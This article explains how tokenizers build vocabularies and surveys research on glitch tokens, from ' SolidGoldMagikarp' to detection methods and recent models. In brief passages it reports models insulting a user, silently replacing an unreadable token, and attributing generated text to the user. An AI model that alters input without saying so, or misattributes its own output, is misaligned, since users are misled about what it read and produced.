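# How tokenization affects factual reliability and behavior in language models

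## How tokenizers turn text into model input

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. Because the network computes only with numbers, a separate program called the tokenizer converts input text into numbers and the model's output back into text. The tokenizer splits text into tokens, each of which is an entry in a fixed list called the vocabulary. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single byte.

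The model processes only these tokens, so the tokenizer is an obvious possible cause when the model misspells a word or garbles an unusual name. It is seldom the only one, because the words a tokenizer splits are mostly rare, and a model has had little training text to learn about them from. Much of the research on tokenization and factual reliability is an attempt to tell these two causes apart.

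### Why models use tokens

Early neural translation systems used whole words as their units. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) point out in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* that these systems' vocabularies were typically limited to 30,000 to 50,000 words, while languages keep producing words that such a list doesn't contain. Of 100 rare words they took from German training text, 56 were compounds and 21 were names.

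Using single characters as tokens would avoid unknown words but make sequences much longer. By the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, one token covers about four characters of English, so sequences would be about four times as long. Standard attention, the operation that relates each position in a text to the others, would then need about sixteen times as much computation, because its computation grows with the square of the length. Subword tokens are a compromise that keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones into reusable parts.

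### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

The most common way to choose the parts is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a data compression method. Sennrich and colleagues adapted it to words. The procedure starts with single characters as units and counts how often each pair of adjacent units appears in a sample of text. It joins the most frequent pair into a new unit, adds that unit to the vocabulary, and counts again. Each such step is a merge rule. The final vocabulary contains the starting characters plus one entry for each merge, so developers set its size by deciding when to stop.

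A small example corpus used by Sennrich and colleagues contains "low" 5 times, "lower" 2 times, "newest" 6 times and "widest" 3 times. Their version also adds a mark at the end of each word, which this one leaves out. The pair "e" + "s" occurs in "newest" and "widest", so its count is 6 + 3 = 9. The pair "s" + "t" has the same count, and this example breaks the tie by choosing "es".

| Merge | Highest pair counts before it | New token | The words after it |
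|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e+s 9, s+t 9, w+e 8 | es | l o w, l o w e r, n e w es t, w i d es t |
| 2 | es+t 9, l+o 7, o+w 7 | est | l o w, l o w e r, n e w est, w i d est |
| 3 | l+o 7, o+w 7 | lo | lo w, lo w e r, n e w est, w i d est |
| 4 | lo+w 7 | low | low, low e r, n e w est, w i d est |

Early merges change which pairs are available later. Before the first merge, "w" + "e" has a count of 8, one less than the most frequent pairs. After "e" and "s" merge into "es", the "w" in "newest" is followed by "es" instead of "e", so the count of "w" + "e" drops to 2.

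The vocabulary now has ten letters and four merged units. To encode "lowest", a word that never occurred in the corpus, the tokenizer splits it into letters and applies the merge rules in the order it learned them, producing l o w es t, then l o w est, then lo w est, and finally low est.

That result happens to match the grammar of the word, which is a stem plus a superlative ending. The documentation for OpenAI's tokenizer library, *tiktoken*, gives a similar example, in which "encoding" is split into "encod" and "ing". But BPE works from frequency alone, and its cuts often match the grammar poorly. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) compared nine tokenizers with a reference set of Hindi and Marathi words divided into their meaningful parts. For every tokenizer, at most 35% of the cuts made inside words fell on the boundaries between those parts.

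The procedure also leaves unused entries in the vocabulary. After the fourth merge, the example corpus no longer uses six of the fourteen entries: the letters "l", "o", "s" and "t" and the merged units "es" and "lo". Every occurrence of them has become part of "est" or "low". Sennrich and colleagues noticed the same with "safeguar", which occurred in their data only inside "safeguard".

Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, is the usual measure of how finely a tokenizer splits text. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) measured a fertility of 1.3 for English, 1.5 for French and 1.7 for German with the tokenizer of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. GPT-2's older tokenizer reached 7.5 for Hindi. Because fertility is an average, it doesn't show how much token counts vary between words in the same language. *The difference between tokens and words* (2025) gives the example of an OpenAI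 vocabulary in which " trumpet" is a single token but "flugelhorn" takes more than one.

WordPiece and Unigram are alternatives to BPE that also rely on how often strings appear in the training text. WordPiece merges pairs, as BPE does, but picks the pairs that most improve the likelihood of the text. Unigram starts with a large set of candidate tokens and prunes it.

### Spaces, capitals and bytes

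Before merging anything, the tokenizer splits the text at spaces and certain other places, a step called pre-tokenization. Merges cannot cross these splits. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) explains that most tokenizers therefore cannot make "New York" a single token, however often it occurs. GPT-2's rules always separate "we" from "'ll", while those of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, allow "we'll" as a single token. Rules for digits also differ. GPT-4's tokenizer, for example, splits "1337" into "133" and "7".

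GPT-style tokenizers usually keep a space together with the word after it. They treat " red", "red" and " Red" as three different strings, each of which may or may not have its own token. The programmer Simon Willison found that " David", with a leading space, is token 3271, while "David" is token 11006. The numbers don't show that these are the same name, so a model has to learn the connection from its training text. A word that is one token in the middle of a sentence may also be several tokens at the start of a line.

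A tokenizer also needs a way to handle characters outside its vocabulary. Unicode, the standard catalogue of the world's characters, lists more than 150,000, and many vocabularies have fewer entries than that. The tokenizer of T5, an older Google model, cannot represent curly braces, and Altıntaş and colleagues note that this makes T5 a poor fit for many programming languages.

The common solution is byte fallback. Computers generally store text in the UTF-8 encoding, which uses one byte for a basic Latin letter, digit or punctuation mark and two to four bytes for any other character. A byte has only 256 possible values, so a vocabulary that includes all 256 can spell any text, byte by byte if necessary. Byte-level BPE, used in GPT-2 and many later models, starts merging from these bytes rather than from characters.

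How often a tokenizer falls back to single bytes depends on its vocabulary. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong et al., 2026) compares three tokenizers on 540 MB of public text in 33 languages. With the tokenizer of Qwen3.8, a recent model from Alibaba, 18% of the tokens in English web text were single bytes, but almost all of these were ordinary digits and punctuation. Bytes from broken-up characters made up 0.045% of the tokens in English, 0.44% in Chinese and 45% in Amharic. For Hebrew, the share was 0.22% with Qwen3.8, 12% with MiniMax-M3.1-Flash and 44% with MiniCPM5-2B. The text was the same for all three tokenizers, so the differences come from how much of the script each vocabulary covers.

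### From tokens to vectors

Every vocabulary entry has a number, its token ID. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer turns "Hello world" into 15496 and 995 (*Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*, fast.ai, 2025). The model uses each ID as a row number to look up the token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, in its embedding table. In the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8, the table has 248,320 rows of 5,120 numbers each, or about 1.27 billion numbers. At the end of the network, an output matrix produces a score for every vocabulary entry. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

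A token ID contains no letters. If "dogs" is one token, its embedding has to represent both the animal and the plural, and the input doesn't show the final "s". If the tokenizer splits the word into "dog" and "s", the model can reuse what it learned about "dog" but has to combine two tokens, so neither option is better in general.

### One text, many tokenizations

For a given text, a BPE tokenizer always produces the same sequence, the canonical tokenization. The vocabulary usually permits others. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, call these non-canonical, and use " cat" as their illustration. Suppose a vocabulary contains " cat", " ca", " c", "cat", "ca" and "at", besides the space and the single letters. Writing the space as ␣, there are eight ways to spell the string:

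- ␣cat
- ␣ca + t
- ␣c + at
- ␣ + cat
- ␣c + a + t
- ␣ + ca + t
- ␣ + c + at
- ␣ + c + a + t

If the merge rules produce the single token " cat", that is the canonical form and the other seven are non-canonical, although all eight decode to the same text. A string of n characters can be cut at any of its n − 1 gaps, so it has up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ tokenizations, which is more than half a million for 20 characters. Real vocabularies allow fewer because they lack many of the necessary pieces. With the fourteen-token vocabulary above, "lowest" has nine tokenizations, because "low" and "est" can each be tokenized in three ways. Training with an ordinary BPE tokenizer exposes a model only to the canonical form.

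### A vocabulary fixed before training

Developers normally build the tokenizer before they train the network. They run BPE on a sample of text, freeze the vocabulary and merge rules, and convert the training corpus into token IDs. Each row of the embedding table belongs to one token, so changing the vocabulary later would leave some rows unused and others untrained. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026) argues for designing the tokenizer and model together, through repeated rounds of testing and revision. But it also warns that learning both at once is risky, because the tokens would keep changing while the network learned to represent them.

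A tokenizer can be trained on much less text than the model, and on a different kind of text. Alqahtani and colleagues cite evidence that tokenizers stop improving at roughly 150 to 180 GB of training text. Alibaba reported training Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, or about 144,000 GB at roughly four bytes per token. If the two sets of text differ in kind, the vocabulary may include tokens that rarely appear in the model's training data. For example, a tokenizer trained on web text full of the typo "teh" may give "teh" its own token, which would hardly ever appear if the model were trained on edited prose.

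Many developers skip the first stage and reuse an existing tokenizer, which saves work and keeps models compatible with one another but also carries over any flaws in the vocabulary. Meta used GPT-2's tokenizer for its OPT models, and OpenAI uses o200k_base for models from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Arimbur and colleagues compared DeepSeek's published files and found that the vocabulary and merge rules stayed the same from V3 through V4.1.

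Anthropic does not publish its current tokenizer. It changed tokenizers with Claude Opus 4.7, and *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's estimate that the new one would produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens from the same input. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) used Anthropic's token-counting service to measure the tokenizer that Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 share. That tokenizer needed about 84,000 tokens for an English news collection that other companies' tokenizers encoded in 52,000 to 54,000.

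Published vocabularies have grown about fivefold since GPT-2:

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary entries | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | Gubler |
| Llama 3.1 | 128,256 | Gubler |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 128,815 | Arimbur and colleagues |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 130,560 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Mistral-Nemo | 131,072 | Arimbur and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | 163,842 | Gubler |
| OpenAI o200k_base | 200,019 | Arimbur and colleagues |
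| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 200,061 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen3.8 | 248,077 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 | 262,145 | Gubler |

A larger vocabulary shortens sequences but enlarges the embedding table. In *Solar Open Technical Report*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) say the larger table adds negligible overhead for models above 100 billion parameters. But size alone does not guarantee good coverage. In Gubler's samples, an average language used 16.8% of GPT-2's vocabulary but only 5.3% of Gemma 3's, whose entries are spread over many more scripts.

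Differences in vocabulary also make it hard to compare models fairly. A common measure of how well a model predicts text is bits per byte (lower is better). *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) applied it to untrained models that give every token the same probability. Each token then takes log₂ V bits, where V is the vocabulary size. A larger V means fewer tokens but more bits for each, and on English web text the score was best at about 24,000 entries. Because the models were untrained, the differences in score came from the tokenizer alone.

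Altıntaş and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by training fourteen models with the same architecture, data sources and starting values but different tokenizers. The amount of text still varied, because each model received 100 billion tokens. That was 100 GB of text for the byte-level model and 471 GB for the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer. As a check, the team also trained four of the models on equal amounts of text.

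Tokenization can cause problems at several stages between the input text and the answer. The vocabulary may contain under-trained tokens, which are so rare in the model's training text that their embeddings have barely moved from their starting values. The tokenizer may split a name or number in a way that hides its structure, and an extra space or capital letter may change the split. The network's layers then have to combine the pieces of a word before they can retrieve information about it, and they may do so incompletely. At the output, the model assigns probabilities to tokens rather than to words or claims, so the probability of a correct answer depends partly on how the tokenizer splits it.

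## Glitch tokens: vocabulary entries that models handle badly

A glitch token is a vocabulary entry that makes a model misread, misrepeat or otherwise mishandle its input. For example, a user may paste in a username and get an answer about an unrelated word. The usual explanation is that the token is under-trained, meaning it received too little training, but this doesn't account for every glitch token. For two closely related Llama models, a test for mishandled tokens and a test for under-trained tokens gave counts that differ by a factor of forty.

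### The discovery of " SolidGoldMagikarp"

Rumbelow and Watkins found the best-known glitch token by accident in January 2023, while at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI alignment research. They were developing a method that searches for prompts leading to a chosen output, and as part of it they sorted the tokens that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share into clusters with similar embeddings. To see what a cluster had in common, they looked up the token nearest its centre. The same few strings kept turning up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", even though they rarely belonged to the cluster. Rumbelow and Watkins give the technical details in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*.

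The embeddings of these tokens lay close to the average of all embeddings in two models. Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed, wrongly, that they were the shortest. In GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's tokenizer, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was 0.063 from the average, while the mean distance for all tokens was 1.0. The smallest GPT-2 model was similar. Closeness to the average was a useful clue in these models but is not a general test, because in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, the strange tokens were among the farthest from the average and common words such as " It" and " That" were the nearest. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the embeddings of rare tokens stay near their starting values, which may differ between models.

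When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat glitch tokens, it returned "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "182" for " TheNitromeFan". An early GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions said it couldn't hear, spelled out a different word, or insulted the user ("You're a jerk."). Some replies changed from one run to the next even at temperature 0, the setting that should remove randomness. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several replies were almost equally probable, so tiny rounding errors determined which one the model produced.

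Other failures were harder to notice. When a reader asked ChatGPT to repeat "2+5=ertodd", it answered "2+5=7". The model had replaced the unreadable token with something that fit the context, and nothing in the reply showed the substitution.

To find more cases, Rumbelow and Watkins asked the GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. Simple text matching removed all but a few thousand. They then gave the rest to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which left 374. They called 133 of these "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". Many of the confused tokens were pieces of longer words. For example, ChatGPT returned "sovereignty" for "ignty" and "physics" for "ysics". Evidently, it had learned something about these tokens, but its training data seldom or never contained them alone.

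A separate experiment shows that the strings themselves were not too difficult to copy. Rumbelow and Watkins gave three models a few examples of copying and then a string to copy. They used 85 strange tokens, 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

| Model | Strange tokens copied | English words copied | Nonsense strings copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18 of 85 (21%) | 82% | 89% |
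| GPT-2 XL | 43 of 85 (51%) | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 (20%) | 100% | 100% |

The tokenizer splits a nonsense string into several familiar tokens, which the model can copy one at a time, even though the string is at least as unfamiliar as a username. A glitch token, however, reaches the model as a single ID that the model has little information about.

By 14 February 2023, ChatGPT no longer failed in this way, apparently because OpenAI had changed something, but the older GPT-3 model still produced strange replies.

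### Where the strings came from

Readers of the first report soon traced several of the names to r/counting, a Reddit forum where members take turns posting the next whole number. The usernames " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" belonged to two of its most active members, who had each posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments. Other strings came from add-ons for the video games Kerbal Space Program and Minecraft, from the mobile game Puzzle & Dragons, and probably from the page code of online shops.

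If developers build the tokenizer on pages like these but filter them out before training the model, the strings get tokens that rarely appear in the training data. That this happened with GPT-2 and GPT-3 is an inference, because OpenAI has not published the data for either step. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* reports that a later search of OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, found the source of almost every token on Rumbelow and Watkins's list. If the recreation is accurate, GPT-2's training data did contain many of these strings, at least in some form.

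The evidence is more direct for StarCoder2, an open model for programming, because its developers published the tokenizer's training data. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traced several of the model's long junk tokens to a single document that tested how long a variable name can be in Java. A list of Wordle solutions, sorted by dialect, produced tokens such as "Ostschwizertütsch", which refers to a form of Swiss German. BPE counts how often a pair of tokens occurs but not how many documents it occurs in, so one repetitive file can add an entry to the vocabulary.

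Merging also leaves fragments in the vocabulary, such as "safeguar" in the data of Sennrich and colleagues. GPT-2's vocabulary contains " TheNitrome" because BPE built it as a step toward " TheNitromeFan". Ordinary text seldom contains the shorter string without the rest of the username, so the shorter token would be rare even in training data with plenty of r/counting text.

Some junk entries come from errors in preparing the data. The tokenizer of Yi, a Chinese and English model, has entries such as "nConsequently". Land and Bartolo suspect the "n" is left over from incorrectly processed line breaks.

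### Why the embedding stays untrained

Each training step compares the model's predictions for a batch of text with the actual next tokens and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. Only the embedding table rows for tokens in the batch affect the predictions, so reducing the error adjusts only those rows. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step. If the decay covers the whole table, the row of a token that never occurs gradually shrinks towards zero. Without decay, it keeps its random starting value.

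The output matrix works differently. Let wᵢ be its row for token i and h the vector that the network has computed from the preceding text. The score for token i is wᵢ · h, and pᵢ is the resulting probability. With plain gradient descent, one training step changes the row as follows:

wᵢ ← wᵢ − η(pᵢ − yᵢ)h

Here η is the step size, and yᵢ is 1 if token i is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. For a token that is never correct, yᵢ is always 0, so every step moves its row slightly in the direction opposite to h. All unused tokens receive nearly the same updates, so their rows end up pointing in a similar direction. Their scores become very low, as they should for tokens that never come next.

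The model then cannot interpret the token in its input, and it gives the token almost no probability when it should output it. Repeating the string requires the model to both interpret the token and output it.

Whether a user encounters a glitch token can depend on a single space. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 about the game studio Nitrome. When a space separated "The" from "Nitrome", the tokenizer split the name into "Nit" and "rome", and the model answered correctly. Without the space, "TheNitrome" became one token, and the model wrote about curry dishes.

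### Finding under-trained tokens in the weights

Testing a whole vocabulary by hand is slow, and training data is seldom public, so Land and Bartolo looked for signs of under-training in the weights. They first removed entries they could not test properly. Some were pieces of characters that don't form valid text alone. Others were unreachable, meaning the tokenizer never produces them. Decoding such an entry to text and encoding that text again gives a different ID. In Cohere's Command R models, for example, more than 1,400 emoji tokens added by hand were unreachable.

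The next step depends on whether the model uses separate tables for input and output. If it does, Land and Bartolo compute the length, or norm, of each input embedding eᵢ:

‖eᵢ‖ = √(eᵢ₁² + eᵢ₂² + … + eᵢₘ²)

A short embedding suggests that the token has had little training, but this depends on how the developers applied weight decay. The first version of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained without weight decay, so its unused embeddings did not shrink towards zero.

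Other models use one table for both input and output, an arrangement called tied embeddings. Every training step then changes every row, and length is less informative. Land and Bartolo start with a set R of tokens that they know to be unused, such as placeholders reserved for later additions, and average their rows:

u = (1/|R|) Σ wᵢ, summed over the tokens i in R

They then measure how far each row's direction differs from that of u:

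dᵢ = 1 − (wᵢ · u) / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖u‖)

A row that points the same way as u has a distance of 0, and one at right angles to u has a distance of 1. Tokens whose rows have low distances are suspected glitch tokens. The method needs at least a few tokens that are known to be unused, which someone may have to pick out by hand.

These indicators rank the vocabulary but provide no cutoff between glitch tokens and normal ones, so Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2% of entries with three prompts each. One prompt contained a long series of examples in which a device copies its input exactly. Another imitated an assistant explaining the meaning of a phrase, and the last repeated the token many times. A normal token should be very probable as the continuation of at least one prompt. They counted a token as a confirmed glitch token if its probability stayed below 1% in all three.

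They checked the method on a later version of OLMo, for which they had counts of each token in the training data. The indicators followed these counts closely across ten orders of magnitude. When they tested all 49,575 eligible tokens with the prompts, they confirmed 191, of which 175 were on the 2% shortlist.

| Model | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed | Confirmed share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
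| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 0.02% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.62% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Command R+ 104B | 255,029 | 5,012 | 75 | 0.03% |

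The figure for Qwen1.5 is probably too low. The prompts confirmed that 83% of its shortlisted tokens were under-trained, so there were likely more beyond the 2% cut-off.

These results also help separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of the training data. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but has about three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 XL. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is among the confirmed tokens in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX and its tokenizer on the same collection of text, and the model has only 10 confirmed tokens. OLMo reuses that tokenizer with different training data and has more than 170. The vocabulary makes such failures possible, but how many occur depends heavily on how closely the model's training text matches the tokenizer's.

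Vocabulary size alone doesn't determine how many glitch tokens a model has. Command R+ has nearly twice as many vocabulary entries as Llama 3 but far fewer confirmed glitch tokens. Gemma 2B and 7B share a vocabulary, yet the smaller model has four times as many confirmed glitch tokens. Their training may also have differed, so this comparison doesn't show that model size is the reason.

Outsiders cannot inspect a closed model's weights, but the model may share a tokenizer with an open one. Land and Bartolo asked several commercial models to reformat a list of passwords containing known under-trained tokens, without changing the passwords. Every OpenAI model they tried from before GPT-4o got many of these tokens wrong, and some then could not tell the original string from their incorrect copy. The researchers also confirmed a few candidates from Claude 2's published tokenizer in Claude 2.1,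 but none of these caused errors in Claude 3, which apparently had a new tokenizer.

### Searching by behavior

Tokens can also cause errors for reasons other than under-training, so Li and colleagues searched for the errors directly. They asked models to repeat a token, spell it with hyphens between the letters, and give its length in characters. They counted a token as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. They found 7,895 glitch tokens across seven models and 182,517 tokens from three tokenizers.

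Glitch tokens varied between models that shared a tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had 1,827 glitch tokens in common, an overlap of 65%. For the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, the overlap was 34%. A fixed list of glitch tokens for each tokenizer would therefore miss many failures and flag tokens that a particular model handles well.

Querying a model about every token took Li and colleagues between four and eleven hours per open model. Their faster method, GlitchHunter, relies on glitch tokens having similar embeddings. It links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours and gives each link a weight:

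W(i, j) = exp(−max(0, d(i, j) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

Here d(i, j) is the distance between the two embeddings, ρᵢ is the distance from token i to its nearest neighbour, and σᵢ adjusts for how crowded the area around token i is. A link to the nearest neighbour has a weight of 1, and the weight falls as the distance grows.

The Leiden algorithm, a standard way to find densely linked groups in a network, then divides the tokens into many small clusters. GlitchHunter tests a random 5% of each cluster with the three tasks and drops clusters whose samples contain too few glitch tokens. It rebuilds the network from the remaining tokens and repeats the process until it drops no more tokens.

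On eight open models, 99.4% of the tokens that GlitchHunter reported were glitch tokens by the three-task definition, and it found 63.2% of all glitch tokens. It took between 41 minutes and about two hours per model. The method misses many glitch tokens because it is likely to discard one surrounded by normal tokens along with the rest of its cluster.

GlitchMiner avoids the assumption that glitch tokens lie together. Wu (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, looks for tokens that leave the model unsure what to write next. The measure is the entropy of the prediction:

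H = −Σ pᵥ log pᵥ, summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally probable. Tokens are discrete, so a search can't move smoothly from one to the next. But their embeddings are lists of numbers, and the gradient of H shows how to change an embedding to raise the entropy. GlitchMiner uses the gradient to choose promising tokens near the current one, tests them, and continues from there. Wu reports that, on ten models from five families, GlitchMiner was more accurate than earlier methods and used fewer queries.

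Uncertainty is only a proxy for error. ChatGPT reliably returned "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp", and a model that is consistently wrong in this way may have low entropy. *GlitchProber* (2024) instead classifies tokens by the activity of the model's middle layers. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86 on five open models.

### Rare tokens with long embeddings

In September 2025, Lennart Finke found an exception to the rule that under-trained tokens have short embeddings while using gpt-oss to look for strings that GPT-5 could not handle. OpenAI had published the weights of gpt-oss but not those of GPT-5. Both models use the o200k vocabulary, so unusual rows in gpt-oss's embedding table could point to tokens that GPT-5 handles badly.

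About 936 of the 200,000 or so tokens fitted the old rule. Their embeddings had norms of about 2, and nearly all were reserved entries or bytes that valid text seldom or never contains. Common English tokens such as " accordingly" and " code" were at the other end of the range, with norms of about 245. Among tokens containing characters outside the basic Latin set, Finke found that those with the highest norms, around 200, included Abkhaz words and many phrases from Chinese gambling and pornography websites.

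GPT-5 mishandled a number of these. When Finke asked it to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it replied with a word for "people" in Malayalam, a language of southern India. The meanings are too close to be a coincidence, so the model had probably learned roughly what the token means but not how to reproduce it.

The long embeddings are evidence that these tokens occurred in training. If they had not, weight decay should have left their embeddings with a length of around 2, like those of the other unused entries. Finke concluded that the model had seen at least some of the tokens, though perhaps only a few times.

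This doesn't explain why the norms were so high. The optimizer may be one reason. Common optimizers such as Adam divide each adjustment to a weight by the size of that weight's recent adjustments, so a row that seldom changes can move a long way when it does. Nobody has tested whether this happened in gpt-oss. Searching for short embeddings would have missed these tokens. Land and Bartolo had already found that GPT-4o mishandled similar Chinese lottery phrases, but they did so by examining the vocabulary and prompting the model.

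Finke next tested whether models recognized about fifty of the Chinese tokens with the highest norms. Five OpenAI models had to translate each token and name its language, four times. Of the 49 tokens in the published results, GPT-5 was right every time for 18 and wrong every time for 19. Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, always answered correctly, so the phrases were not hard to understand for a model that received them as other tokens.

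A correct translation is also strong evidence that the token appeared in the model's training data, because a token ID contains no characters that would reveal its meaning. Finke could therefore infer that GPT-5's training text included phrases from adult websites, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Determining whether a particular text was in a model's training data is called membership inference, and it is usually very difficult with commercial models.

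The models were more likely to recognize strings with more search results on GitHub, a code-sharing site (rank correlation of 0.45). Some projects there contain spam, and others lists of words to block. But strings that are common on GitHub may also be common elsewhere, so the correlation doesn't prove where OpenAI got the text.

Unwanted phrases can also be common in training data. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) examined the output matrix of Qwen2.5-1.5B and found clusters of ethically troubling words among its strongest patterns. The paper interprets this as a sign that such words were over-represented in the training data. A strange or offensive vocabulary entry may therefore be either undertrained or heavily trained.

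### How the test changes the count

Recent studies that test every token in the vocabulary report many more glitch tokens. They ask the model to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about repairing glitch tokens, applied these tasks to ten open models and counted any token that failed at least one. It found 22,026 glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, or 17.17% of its vocabulary, and 29,451 in Qwen3.8-27B, or 11.86%.

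They also recounted the same answers under stricter definitions. The percentages below follow from their counts.

| Model | Fails to repeat | Fails to repeat or spell | Fails any of the three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 12.9% | 17.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.8% | 10.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.8% | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.3% | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 9.0% | 13.4% | 18.4% |
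| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 9.6% | 13.8% | 19.5% |

Land and Bartolo had confirmed 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B, which has the same vocabulary size as Llama-3.1-8B. The three-task count is about forty times as high, and the count from the repetition task alone is more than twenty times as high.

Part of the gap comes from differences between the tests. Land and Bartolo tested only the 2,540 most suspicious tokens, and counted a token as a failure only if the model gave it almost no probability after many examples. Tang and colleagues asked the model directly, and only once, to repeat a string, and the output had to match byte for byte, so the model would fail if it left out a space or completed a fragment. One of the glitch tokens they found in Qwen3.8 is "rastructure", which most people would write only as part of "infrastructure". It resembles the "merely confused" tokens of 2023.

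A model may fail the spelling and counting tasks even on a word it understands, because they require knowledge of letters, which a token ID doesn't show. Tokens on which a model failed only the counting task made up between 15% and 29% of each model's total. Tang and colleagues note that every model passed this task on at least 80% of its vocabulary, and infer that the failures have more to do with particular tokens than with a general inability to count. But the tokens that passed may have been shorter or more common. The researchers also switched off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning, which might have helped it with spelling and counting.

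The larger Llama model had 28% fewer glitch tokens than the smaller one, though both use the same vocabulary. Many of the smaller model's failures must therefore depend on what it learned, not only on the vocabulary.

The broad definition also includes tokens that are not rare. Li and colleagues found that the glitch tokens from their seven models made up, on average, between 2% and 3.4% of all tokens in three collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. GPT-4's glitch tokens made up 2.6% of the largest collection, or nearly 11 million occurrences. Tokens this common in ordinary chatbot text are probably not all under-trained.

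Tang and colleagues tested whether models could use glitch tokens correctly in tasks other than spelling, using 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models. The models answered 44% of questions about entities correctly, copied 40% of the strings exactly, and completed 53% of the names in program code. Accuracy across the three tasks averaged 45%, and it rose to 68% when the researchers fed the same strings to the models as different tokens. The 23-point rise is a fairly direct measure of the harm the original tokens did, because the text and the model stayed the same. The remaining errors may come from the difficulty of the tasks, gaps in the models' knowledge, or the replacement tokens.

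### Reports on the newest models

The figures for Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 show that current open models still have tokens they handle badly. There is less evidence on the leading closed models. The three-task test used in *GlitchPatch* comes from *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, which Tang, Qi and colleagues published in August 2026. They reported their findings to nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In *GlitchPatch* they also cite a bug report from an OpenAI forum about ChatGPT repeating a token endlessly while running GPT-6. A model can loop for many reasons, so such a report is weak evidence of a glitch token unless someone identifies the token and shows that replacing it stops the loop.

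Their other recent example probably isn't a glitch token. In July 2026, a forum user called Hruss described a prompt for Claude Opus 5 in *Opus 5 Glitch Text*: the words "see the below" with a dash underneath. Claude often responded with what looked like someone else's message or a whole conversation. Hruss at first thought that Claude was leaking other users' prompts.

Hruss came to prefer the explanation that Claude was acting like a base model, which is trained only to continue text. The prompt refers to something below it, but nothing follows. A base model would write the missing part, and Claude seemed to do the same. When Hruss asked where the text came from, Claude consistently attributed it to the user. Changing the wording to "see the math proof below" or "see the story below" usually produced a proof or a story.

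An under-trained token is a poor explanation for these details. The words are ordinary and dashes are among the most common punctuation marks in English, so Claude must have seen them very often in training. It also didn't misread them, since it produced the kind of text that the prompt mentioned.

Readers who tried the prompt had mixed results. One got the strange behavior about 70% of the time in Anthropic's app after changing the type of dash. Another failed more than 30 times in the app but succeeded through the developer interface. A third found the prompt worked almost every time with reasoning turned off. Some thought the behavior depended on the account, and at least one reported that Anthropic had since fixed it in the app.

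They also disagreed about the cause. One reader compared the dash to a mark that separates documents in training data, after which a model would begin a new document. Another noticed that many outputs dealt with mental illness or flattery and suspected that they resembled examples from safety training. Hruss replied that people were more likely to post striking outputs than ordinary ones such as recipes. Another suggestion was that Claude had lost track of who was speaking.

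The exact form of the dash seems to matter, so how the tokenizer splits the prompt may still contribute. Outsiders can't easily check this, because they have neither the tokenizer nor the weights of Opus 5.

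## How models rebuild words and names from fragments

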